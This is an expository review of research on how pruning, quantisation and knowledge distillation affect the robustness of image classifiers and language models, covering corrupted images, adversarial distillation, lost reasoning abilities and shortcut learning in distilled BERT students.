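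Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how far a network can be smaller before it does worse on a given kind of data. They define its prune potential on a data source $D$ as

$$P(D) = \max \{\, s : \mathrm{err}_D(\theta_s) - \mathrm{err}_D(\theta) \le 0.5\% \,\}$$

where $\theta$ is the original network, $\theta_s$ is the network after pruning to sparsity $s$ and retraining, and $\mathrm{err}_D$ is the share of examples from $D$ that a network gets wrong. The table compares prune potential on clean images with the average over many corruptions. The first three networks classified CIFAR-10 images and the last classified ImageNet images.

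| Network | Single weights: clean | Single weights: corrupted | Filters: clean | Filters: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

On clean images, VGG16 and WRN16-8 could each lose 98% of their weights. Corrupted images revealed a large difference between them.

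For ResNet20, the prune potential under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise was close to zero, so almost any pruning increased error enough to count as a failure, though this takes an increase of only 0.6 points. Across all corruptions, removing single weights increased ResNet20's error by over 2 points more than it did on clean images, and removing filters increased it by over 3 points more.

Despite these extra mistakes, pruned networks seem to rely on much the same cues as the originals, though less reliably when noise disturbs those cues. Liebenwein and colleagues hid 90% of the pixels in each image, keeping those that mattered most to the original ResNet20. Its pruned versions could still classify the images confidently, except those pruned so heavily that they had also lost accuracy on clean images. A separately trained network of the same design could not classify them confidently.

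Training on corrupted images partly reduced the loss of robustness. When Liebenwein and colleagues added nine corruptions to both training and retraining, accuracy on other corruptions followed clean accuracy more closely as they pruned. The prune potential was still low or erratic for some of these other corruptions. The test was also fairly easy, because the training and test corruptions both included noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against any pruning if unexpected changes in the data are likely, and recommend pruning fully only if training can cover every expected change.

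### Pruning methods that preserve robustness

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that such losses come from unsuitable pruning methods. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images:

- Fine-tuning trains the full network, prunes it once and trains it for another 40 epochs at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).
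- Gradual magnitude pruning, which Hooker and colleagues used, deletes the smallest weights in many small steps during training.
- Weight rewinding trains the network, deletes the smallest 20% of its weights, returns the rest to their values from early in training and trains again. It repeats this until the network is sparse enough.
- Learning-rate rewinding follows the same cycle but keeps the trained weights. It resets only the learning rate, which starts high again in every round.
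- Edge-popup never trains the weights. It starts from a network with random weights and uses the training data to find a subset of them that already classifies images well.
- Biprop also searches a random network, and reduces each remaining weight to one of two values.

The last four build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could reach similar accuracy if trained alone. Edge-popup and biprop rely on a stronger version, in which the small network works without training of its weights.

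Fine-tuning and gradual pruning made the networks less robust to corrupted images, especially at high sparsity, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues' findings. The other four methods mostly matched or improved on the unpruned network's robustness. The table lists ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, then on corrupted ones. The unpruned network scored 95.1 and 73.7.

| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
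|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6 / 75.7 | 95.6 / 76.1 | 95.7 / 75.6 |
| Weight rewinding | 94.9 / 74.4 | 95.2 / 74.3 | 95.1 / 74.3 |
| Edge-popup | 94.4 / 74.4 | 94.1 / 76.0 | 92.7 / 73.4 |
| Biprop | 94.1 / 74.3 | 93.6 / 74.6 | 92.1 / 73.4 |

Another experiment kept ResNet18 at 95% sparsity and changed the pruning procedure one step at a time. With one round of pruning and long fine-tuning, accuracy on corrupted images was 70.9%. Resetting the learning rate raised it to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%, a total gain of more than 4 points. With learning-rate rewinding, increasing sparsity from 80% to 95% made almost no difference.

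Diffenderfer and colleagues say it is unclear why only some methods work. One plausible reason is that repeated pruning removes only a few weights at a time, and a high learning rate lets the remaining weights change enough to replace the deleted ones. A single large cut followed by small adjustments may restore only the functions the network uses on common images.

Longer training could also explain part of the gain. By their formula, reaching 95% sparsity in 13 rounds takes about 2,080 epochs, while the unpruned network trained for 160. A fairer test would train the unpruned network for just as long. Extra training can't explain all of the improvement, though, because edge-popup used only 250 epochs and still gained 2.3 points at 90% sparsity.

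The method also can't fully explain why Liebenwein and colleagues found more harm, because they too pruned in rounds and restarted the learning rate each time. Diffenderfer and colleagues point to the size of the original network. ResNet20 is small, and they found that edge-popup and biprop worked better at high sparsity when the starting network was larger. But VGG16 and WRN16-8 are both large for CIFAR-10, and only VGG16 lost much prune potential on corrupted images. Diffenderfer and colleagues also report improvements only on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a harder task that probably leaves less spare capacity, Liebenwein and colleagues found a large loss of prune potential even with repeated retraining.

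Training data had a much larger effect than pruning. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies into the training images, raised the unpruned ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. With the same training, a network pruned to 95% sparsity by learning-rate rewinding reached 89.6%. Because pruned networks are smaller, developers can also run several together. Six pruned WideResNet-18 networks together reached 92.75% on corrupted images and used less than a third of the memory of one unpruned network, which scored 89.3% with AugMix.

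### Which abilities language models lose

Language models have many more abilities than image classifiers, so a single average score can hide more. *UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested compressed language models on more than 40 datasets. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B after Wanda or SparseGPT removed half the weights, without retraining. Global-MMLU contains exam questions in 14 languages, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 has harder ones, and IFBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

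| Test | Llama | Wanda | SparseGPT | Qwen | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4 | 40.6 | 48.3 | 71.8 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Global-MMLU | 56.0 | 40.7 | 46.3 | 60.5 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 86.7 | 75.8 | 74.9 |
| MATH-500 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 75.6 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| IFBench | 28.3 | 20.7 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 25.3 | 20.7 |

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression mostly preserves factual knowledge but damages reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction following. The loss is clear in mathematics, where solutions take many steps and small errors can add up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes ten steps correctly 82% of the time, but at 90% per step this falls to 35%.

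Von Rad and colleagues' scoring method exaggerates how much knowledge survives pruning. They divide the pruned model's score by the original's, so Llama keeps 66% of its MMLU score after pruning with Wanda. But guessing alone would score 25%, and Llama kept only 43% of its original margin above that.

The evidence that pruning hurts performance more in languages other than English is even weaker. Llama kept a larger share of its score on Global-MMLU than on MMLU with both pruning methods, while Qwen kept a slightly smaller share. The combined multilingual score looks worse partly because half of it comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. Von Rad and colleagues also found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data.

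Accuracy depended on the pattern of deleted weights as well as their number. When Wanda pruned Llama in the 2:4 pattern, which deletes two of every four weights, Llama's MMLU score fell to 27.6, close to guessing, although the sparsity was still 50%.

### Bias and misleading averages

Developers often check a pruned language model by its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so, like average accuracy, it can hide failures on rare inputs. If the loss rises by 1 on a kind of text that makes up 1% of the tokens, overall perplexity rises by only about 1%, while perplexity on that text rises by a factor of 2.7. Von Rad and colleagues note that much compression research relies on perplexity and tests of factual knowledge, and suggest that the methods may have become good at preserving exactly what these tests measure.

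Such tests can miss bias, and different bias tests can give conflicting results. After pruning with Wanda, Llama's score on BBQ fell from 79.2 to 50.5, while Qwen's fell only from 83.1 to 79.4. But on other fairness tests, which cover stereotypes, disparagement and unequal preferences, Llama kept 85% of its original score and Qwen only 58%. Qwen had kept 90% of its knowledge score, so good performance on other tests did not guarantee fairness. A lower BBQ score doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyped answers, because a damaged model makes more mistakes of every kind.

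Von Rad and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and compression method and found no significant correlation between overall performance and fairness, privacy or safety, which includes refusing harmful requests. The correlation for fairness was 0.36, and a correlation that strong could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The results still show that measuring performance can't replace testing fairness directly.

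### Choosing different calibration data

If pruning deletes the parts of a network that it rarely uses on the calibration data, different data should preserve different abilities. Von Rad and colleagues tested this by calibrating on training examples from two mathematics datasets and one science dataset instead of the usual web text. At the same sparsity, the pruned Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%, recovering almost half of the loss from pruning. Its performance on knowledge tests held up.

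This is close to a best case, because some of the calibration examples came from GSM8K's own training set. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to fit the calibration data, so the gain may not come only from better choices about which weights to remove. Von Rad and colleagues tested only reasoning-focused data, so it is unclear whether the new calibration made the model worse at other tasks, such as writing code.

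The choice of language can matter in the same way. *Multilingual Brain Surgeon*, a 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues, found that adjusting the calibration data can improve multilingual performance after compression, according to von Rad and colleagues. Among the customised models of Zhao and colleagues, the one pruned for Chinese kept much more of its mathematical ability in Chinese than in English.

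Calibration data can also do harm. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision instead of deleting them, often uses a calibration sample too. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated quantisation with the mathematics and science examples, reasoning barely improved, and one model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 79.6 to 54.6. A developer who chooses calibration data to protect one ability therefore has to re-test the abilities those data leave out.

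## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's resistance to adversarial inputs?

A distilled student usually starts from random weights, so it can inherit its teacher's resistance to adversarial inputs only through the teacher's outputs. Ordinary distillation on clean images sometimes passes on much of that resistance and sometimes almost none. Students become more reliably robust if they also train on adversarial images. Even then, some of the most robust teachers produce students that are easier to fool than a network trained without a teacher.

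### Defensive distillation

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, an early defence against adversarial examples in which teacher and student have the same architecture and the student trains at a high temperature. They reported strong protection against an attack that changes a limited number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner soon broke the defence with attacks that limited the number of changed pixels, the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean distance from the original image. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) attributes the apparent protection to gradient masking.

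Training at a high temperature can mask a student's gradients. Suppose a student trains at a temperature of 20 and gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 99.9%. The logits divided by 20 then differ by about 6.9, so the logits themselves differ by about 138. In use, the student runs at a temperature of 1, where the wrong class gets a probability of about $10^{-60}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to this probability, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero because it can't represent positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$. But the class with the largest logit is the same at every temperature, so the decision boundary doesn't move. An attacker can recover a usable gradient by dividing the logits by 20 again, or by attacking the difference between the logits instead of the cross-entropy.

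Goldblum and colleagues distilled an ordinarily trained ResNet18 into another ResNet18 and into the smaller MobileNetV2, both at a temperature of 30. On CIFAR-10, the teacher and both students had over 93% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, so the high temperature did not mask the gradients well enough to stop a standard attack.

### What a student learns from clean images

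The ordinary distillation loss compares the teacher and the student only at the training images. Suppose a score above zero means the right class. If the teacher's score at a training image is 2 and falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image by at least 2 units to fool the teacher. A student with the same score at that image has no distillation loss there, even if its score falls by 20 per unit in some direction, which lets the attacker fool it at a distance of 0.1.

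In practice, a student can still inherit much of a robust teacher's resistance from the teacher's outputs on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues distilled several robust teachers into MobileNetV2, using only clean images and the teacher's outputs. They trained one teacher with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked versions of an image. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

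| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.5 / 44.5 | 76.9 / 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.4 / 45.8 | 92.5 / 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 84.9 / 56.6 | 85.6 / 21.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 59.9 / 28.4 | 25.5 / 1.3 |

The student of the ResNet18 kept most of its teacher's robustness, while the students of the larger and more robust WideResNets kept much less of theirs. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised robust accuracy from 32.1% to 38.2%. This gives the student more points at which to match the teacher, so the gain fits the idea that the student is too loosely constrained between training images.

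Adding the true labels to the loss reduced robustness. With a weight of 1% on the labels, the robust accuracy of the ResNet18's student fell from 38.2% to 28.4%. With a weight of 50%, it fell to 2.7%, while clean accuracy rose to 92.1%. The true labels probably lead the student to use any feature that works on clean images, including those that attackers can exploit.

Differences in the weight given to the labels also explain much of the apparent disagreement between studies. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that ordinary distillation fails to preserve robustness, but they gave the labels half the weight. Their MobileNetV2 student, distilled from a TRADES WideResNet, had 6.0% robust accuracy, compared with 21.7% when Goldblum and colleagues left the labels out. Using labels is common practice, so a developer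 who distils a robust network in the usual way should expect a student with little robustness.

### Training the student on attacked images

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), the method that Goldblum and colleagues propose, combines distillation with adversarial training. In the notation used for ordinary distillation, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, a\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x+d)\big) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_S(x)\big) \Big]$$

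where $d$ is the perturbation that PGD finds against the current student. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at a high temperature. The student receives the attacked image and the teacher the clean one, so the student learns to give the teacher's clean answer everywhere within the permitted distance.

On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 reached 50.4% robust accuracy when distilled from a TRADES WideResNet with about 20 times as many parameters, compared with 46.9% when adversarially trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, adversarially robust distillation (ARD) raised its robust accuracy from 22.8% to 27.6%, close to the teacher's 28.4%. The CIFAR-10 student still had 50.0% accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack, which makes simple gradient masking a less likely explanation for its robustness.

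The student gets most of this robustness from its own adversarial training, and a robust teacher adds several points. When Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet18 with no robustness as the teacher, the ARD student still reached 44.6% robust accuracy. With a robust ResNet18 teacher, the student reached 50.2%, which is higher than the teacher's own 44.5%.

ARD also takes about 41 hours on one graphics card, as long as adversarial training, while ordinary distillation takes 5 hours. A faster version of ARD uses each gradient computation to update both the attack and the weights. It also takes 5 hours, but its student reached only 37.1%.

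### Matching the teacher's gradients

Shao and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of generating attacks. Their method, input gradient alignment, adds a term to ordinary distillation that compares how the two networks' losses change with each pixel:

$$L = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_S(x)) + \lambda_2 T^2\,\mathrm{KL} + \lambda_3 \big\| \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y, p_S(x)) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y, p_T(x)) \big\|_2$$

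KL compares the outputs of the two networks on the clean image, as before, and the $\lambda$s are weights. In the earlier example, the student whose score falls 20 times as fast as the teacher's would now have a high loss, even though its score matches the teacher's on the clean image.

Shao and colleagues prove that if no perturbation up to a certain size changes the teacher's answers, none of that size changes the student's either. The proof has two main assumptions:

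- The student is perfect, meaning that its loss $L$ is exactly zero on every image in the dataset.
- Both networks are linear throughout the region around each image for which the guarantee holds.

The idea is that the value and slope of a linear function at one point determine it everywhere, so two networks that match in both must respond to an attack in the same way. But no real student meets the first assumption, because the label term is zero only if the student gives the right class a probability of exactly 1, which would take infinitely large logits. The result explains why aligning gradients might help, but it doesn't certify the robustness of any trained network.

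They also derive a bound, without these assumptions, on the difference between the two networks' losses under attack. It depends on their clean losses, the mismatch between their gradients and how far each loss departs from linearity near the input. For the gradient-aligned student on CIFAR-10, the departure from linearity alone averaged 4.9 at 8/255. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound is too loose to rule out complete failure.

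The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for MobileNetV2 students of a TRADES WideResNet, with half the weight on the labels in every method.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.9% | 72.3% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary distillation | 92.6% | 12.6% | 6.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 93.0% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
| ARD | 91.7% | 49.5% | 20.7% |
| ARD with gradient alignment | 92.2% | 53.5% | 25.9% |

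Shao and colleagues describe gradient alignment and ARD as comparable, which is roughly true at a perturbation size of 8/255 but not at 4/255. They acknowledge that the label weight also puts ARD at a disadvantage. Goldblum and colleagues used ARD without labels and got 50.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, with clean accuracy about 9 points lower.

Gradient alignment looks more useful on ImageNet, where Shao and colleagues could not get ARD to converge. They used gradient alignment to distil an adversarially trained ResNet50 into a ResNet18. Under PGD attacks that changed pixel values by up to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 (less than 1/255), the student's accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 1.5% after ordinary distillation. At 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the student's accuracy fell to 9.2%, while its teacher's was 49.0%.

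Gradient alignment does not require a very robust teacher either. An ordinarily trained vision transformer had 6.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.003, while its gradient-aligned student had 25.0%. The alignment term may work partly by making the student smoother, regardless of how robust the teacher is.

### More robust teachers, less robust students

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested whether more robust teachers produce more robust students. They used CIFAR-10 and 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and distilled each teacher into ResNet18 with six methods that train on attacked images, including ARD. Without a teacher, ResNet18 reached 40.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with standard adversarial training and 46.5% with TRADES.

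The table lists the teachers by their own robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench names models after the first author of the paper that introduced them. The last column gives the share of training images on which attacks against the student also affect the teacher, in a sense explained below.

| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher's robust accuracy | Students' mean robust accuracy | Transferable images |
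|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 366 | 73.7% | 43.2% | 20% |
| Bartoldson | 79 | 71.6% | 46.5% | 38% |
| Wang | 267 | 70.7% | 46.4% | 37% |
| Cui | 36 | 67.7% | 48.1% | 54% |
| Gowal 2020 | 267 | 65.9% | 48.2% | 58% |
| Rebuffi | 267 | 64.2% | 50.2% | 68% |
| Gowal 2021 | 36 | 63.4% | 42.1% | 15% |
| Huang | 68 | 62.5% | 47.4% | 44% |
| Dai | 36 | 61.6% | 41.8% | 22% |
| Sridhar | 109 | 60.4% | 48.8% | 81% |
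| Carmon | 36 | 59.5% | 48.5% | 65% |
| Gowal 2021 | 13 | 58.5% | 46.7% | 42% |
| Chen | 185 | 57.7% | 50.3% | 93% |
| Chen | 46 | 56.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| Sehwag | 11 | 55.5% | 45.4% | 37% |

The most robust teacher produced some of the worst students, and the second least robust produced the best. Earlier researchers called this robust saturation and blamed the capacity gap, meaning that a small student cannot imitate a much larger teacher. Lee and Chung argue that this explanation is incomplete, and their results support this. Four teachers share one design with 36 million parameters, yet their students' robustness ranges from 41.8% to 48.5%. The Sehwag model has the same architecture as the student, so there is no capacity gap, but its students are still 10 points less robust than it is.

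Across the 15 teachers, the students' mean robust accuracy has a correlation of only 0.06 with the teacher's number of parameters and −0.33 with the teacher's own robust accuracy. Its correlation with the share of transferable images is 0.94. Lee and Chung call an image transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x+d_S)\,\|\,p_T(x)\big) \ge \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x+d_S)\,\|\,p_T(x+d_T)\big)$$

where $d_S$ is a perturbation made against the student and $d_T$ one made against the teacher. The attack on the student must therefore move the teacher's output at least as close to its output under a direct attack as to its clean output.

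Teachers with few transferable images stay very confident on images that fool the student. Their students also show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. With one of the six methods, RSLAD, students of the 36-million-parameter Gowal model lost 7.0 points of robust accuracy between their best and last epochs, and those of the largest Bartoldson model lost 5.4. Students of the smaller Chen model lost only 0.15. Lee and Chung also trained pairs of students on different halves of the data and found that confident teachers made the outputs of the two students in a pair differ much more under attack.

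Transferability probably isn't the direct cause of these failures. In RSLAD, as in ARD, the student learns to match the teacher's outputs on clean images, so the loss doesn't include the teacher's outputs on attacked images. The share of transferable images also depends on how the student is trained. With the same Bartoldson teacher, a different training method raised it from 20% to 33%.

Lee and Chung provide better evidence that the teacher's confidence matters in another experiment, where they mixed increasing proportions of the true label into the outputs of the Rebuffi model, a good teacher. As the proportion rose, the students' outputs varied more with the training data, and overfitting grew with this variation. A very confident teacher gives almost the same targets as hard labels, which removes much of the benefit of distillation.

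### Images that a student cannot learn robustly

Confident targets are harmless when the student can learn to match them under attack. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) therefore looked for training images on which the student can't learn to do this. For each student architecture, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and evaluated the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy from each run. They call an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were robustly unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet18 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet. Larger networks can learn most of the images that a small student can't, so most of those images are not simply mislabelled or unrecognisable.

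They then analysed a simplified two-class problem in which each input has several patches. One patch contains a signal that indicates the class, and the others contain random noise. In most inputs the signal is a feature that the student can detect, but in a few it is a feature that the student, by construction, cannot detect. Two robust teachers are confident on the inputs whose signal the student can detect. On the others, the "good" teacher is undecided, while the "bad" teacher detects the signal and is confident.

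According to the theorem, with high probability, the student learns the detectable feature from either teacher. With the good teacher, it stays almost unresponsive to noise, and its error under attack on new inputs tends to zero. With the bad teacher, it memorises the noise in at least one unlearnable input. Its error under attack on new inputs is then at least about one half, no better than guessing, even though those inputs all contain the feature it has learned.

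The reason lies in the gradient of the loss. If the teacher gives the right class a probability of $q$ and the student gives it $s$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's score is $s - q$. Training then goes through these stages:

1. The student learns the detectable feature, and $s$ approaches $q$ on the ordinary inputs, so they stop changing the weights much.
2. On an unlearnable input, the student detects no signal, so $s$ is about 0.5. With the good teacher, $q$ is 0.5 as well, and the derivative is about zero.
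3. With the bad teacher, $q$ is close to 1, so the derivative is about −0.5 and training keeps pushing the score up. The only thing the student can use is the noise that happens to be in that input, so it memorises the noise.
4. An attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to a new input and outweigh the real signal.

Standard adversarial training behaves like the bad teacher, because a hard label always has $q = 1$.

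The theorem assumes a two-layer network and only a few unlearnable inputs. It also assumes that attacks during training change only the signal patch, while attacks on the finished student can also change the noise patches. Lee and Chung present this as an idealised setting in which distillation still fails. But limiting the training attacks in this way may make failure more likely, because training never includes attacks that exploit memorised noise.

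Their experiments on photographs suggest that the mechanism can also occur without these assumptions. They built CIFAR-10 training sets in which they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. As this share rose, ResNet18 overfitted more both under standard adversarial training and with the Gowal model as its teacher. With the smaller Chen model as its teacher, its robust accuracy stayed stable on new images and below 100% on the training images, as expected if the student did not learn the unlearnable images.

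In another test, they randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained ResNet18 adversarially without a teacher. It still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, and its robust accuracy on new images followed almost the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images hurt robustness much more. This network therefore seems to learn almost nothing useful about resisting attacks from the unlearnable images, even when their labels are correct.

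The resulting loss of robustness barely shows on clean images. Under standard adversarial training, about 10% of the test images were classified correctly under attack when robustness peaked but misclassified under attack by the end of training. Without an attack, the final network still classified more than 95% of these images correctly.

The theory doesn't cover every bad teacher. Lee and Chung also distilled ResNet18 into itself, taking the teacher either from the epoch with the best robust accuracy or from the last epoch. The early teacher reduced overfitting and the late one made it worse, although both had the same capacity as the student. The late teacher was presumably confident because it had memorised the hard images, whereas the theorem assumes a teacher that relies on real features. In both cases, the teacher is confident on images that the student cannot learn robustly, which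 may be why the capacity gap alone predicts so little.

### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

This account suggests a way to choose a teacher before distilling it. Lee and Chung adversarially train one network of the student's design and collect the training images that this network, at its peak, misclassifies under attack. They then measure each candidate teacher's entropy on the attacked versions of those images. Entropy is zero when a model assigns all its probability to one class and 2.3 when it spreads the probability evenly over ten. Across 19 public models, teachers with higher entropy on these images produced more robust students, while the teachers' robust accuracy correlated negatively with their students'.

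The difference is large for the two teachers compared in detail. A Gowal model had 66.1% robust accuracy and an entropy of 0.059, while a Chen model had 57.7% robust accuracy and an entropy of 1.882. Averaged over five distillation methods, the Gowal model's students reached 40.7% under AutoAttack, and the Chen model's students reached 50.6%. Students of the Gowal model lost 7.2 points after their peak, compared with 0.5 for students of the Chen model.

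Entropy can't be the only criterion, since a model that always spreads its probability evenly would score highest and teach the student nothing. The teacher also has to be accurate and reasonably confident on the images the student can learn. ARD uses only the teacher's outputs on clean images, so entropy on attacked images can predict ARD's success only if it reflects how uncertain the teacher is on the clean versions.

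A developer who already has a confident teacher can reduce its influence on hard images. Lee and Chung (2025) propose weighting each training image by the teacher's entropy on the attacked version. With the largest Bartoldson model as the teacher, this gave ResNet18 a robust accuracy of 50.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method. But that earlier method reached 52.6% with the larger Chen model as the teacher, and the weighting added only 0.1 points. Switching to a more suitable teacher therefore improved robust accuracy more than weighting the images did.

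The best student in the 15-teacher comparison reached only 53.5%, about 3 points below its teacher and 20 below the most robust teacher. ResNet18's size doesn't fully explain this limit. The Sehwag model has the same architecture and reached 55.5%, and a Gowal model of nearly the same size reached 58.5%. Both came from research on training with artificially generated images. Images that a small network can't learn when trained on 50,000 photographs may therefore become learnable with more data, and a developer who wants a small robust classifier may gain more from additional training images than from a stronger teacher.

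## Why do distilled students fail on shifted data when they match the teacher on familiar data?

A distilled student often scores within a point or two of its teacher on familiar data but falls much further behind on data from another source. A likely reason is that a shortcut can give the same answers as a sound rule on familiar data, so the student can match the teacher there without learning the rule. Small size also matters, because small models trained without a teacher tend to have the same problem.

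### Smaller versions of BERT

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, studied BERT, a language model from Google with 109 million parameters. They compared it with two distilled students, DistilBERT and MiniLM, with pruned versions, and with two six-layer models made without distillation. They fine-tuned every model on three tasks, each with shifted test data on which common shortcuts fail:

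- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. In its shifted test, HANS, a sentence may repeat the other's words without following from it.
- FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim. The wording of the claim often gives away the answer, but not in the shifted test, Sym1.
- QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. In PAWS-wiki, sentences with nearly the same words can differ in meaning.

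| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Sym1 | QQP | PAWS-wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109M | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| MiniLM | 66M | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 | 89.9 | 46.8 |
| First six layers of BERT | 66M | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 | 90.0 | 46.0 |
| Six layers, trained from scratch | 66M | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 90.0 | 46.4 |
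| BERT, 40% sparsity | 65M | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 90.5 | 46.6 |
| BERT, 70% sparsity | 33M | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 45.4 |

DistilBERT was 1.9 points less accurate than BERT on MNLI and 8.6 points less accurate on HANS. Guessing scores 50% on HANS, so BERT was only 9.8 points above chance and DistilBERT only 1.2. The gap doesn't always widen on shifted data, since it was about the same on PAWS-wiki as on QQP. BERT itself did badly on PAWS-wiki, so DistilBERT could learn little robustness from it.

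Du and colleagues conclude that the compression process contributes substantially to the students' poor robustness. But the six-layer models made without distillation did about as badly on HANS, so most of the drop there probably comes from the models' smaller size.

Pruning did less damage than distillation at about the same size. At 40% sparsity, BERT lost 0.2 points on MNLI and 5.1 on HANS. In another test, Du and colleagues removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the units that combine information from different words. Accuracy stayed between 84.0% and 84.2% on MNLI but fell to between 53.7% and 55.5% on HANS.

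They attribute the failure to compressed models overfitting to examples that a shortcut can solve. On MNLI, the gap between these easy examples and the hard ones grew from 16.1 points at 40% sparsity to 22.7 at 85%. This fits their explanation, but any badly damaged model might fail on the hard examples first.

### Softening the teacher on easy examples

Du and colleagues' remedy, RMC, makes the teacher less confident on examples that look easy. They prune BERT to five sparsities and measure how much the loss on each training example varies among the pruned versions. A large variation marks the example as hard. They convert this into a difficulty $d$ between a chosen minimum and 1, and replace the teacher's probabilities $p_j$ with

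$$s_j = \frac{p_j^{\,d}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,d}}$$

For the hardest example, $d = 1$ and the probabilities stay the same. For the easiest example on MNLI, $d = 0.5$. If the teacher gives that example's three classes probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the student's target becomes about 83%, 8% and 8%. Training on these softer targets therefore does less to make the student extremely confident in a shortcut.

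MiniLM reached 51.4% on HANS when fine-tuned on labels alone, 53.7% when it also learned from BERT's outputs on the task, and 57.8% with RMC. Softening every example equally gave only 53.8%, so it matters which examples the method softens. RMC raised MiniLM's accuracy on MNLI slightly, from 83.1% to 83.7%. BERT at 40% sparsity scored 61.9% on Sym1 with RMC, higher than the original BERT.

### Distillation can also narrow the gap

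In image classification, distillation often makes a small model more robust to shifted data than training on labels alone. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared a ResNet50 teacher with ResNet18 students trained with and without distillation. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet test networks on a visual style absent from training, such as sketches. ColorMNIST reverses the relation between a digit's colour and its label.

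| Shifted dataset | Teacher | Student without distillation | Student with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.6% | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| OfficeHome | 70.7% | 63.5% | 65.4% |
| DomainNet | 38.8% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| ColorMNIST | 11.9% | 11.0% | 12.9% |

Distillation closed over three quarters of the gap on PACS but only about a quarter on OfficeHome. More elaborate methods rarely did better than ordinary distillation on average.

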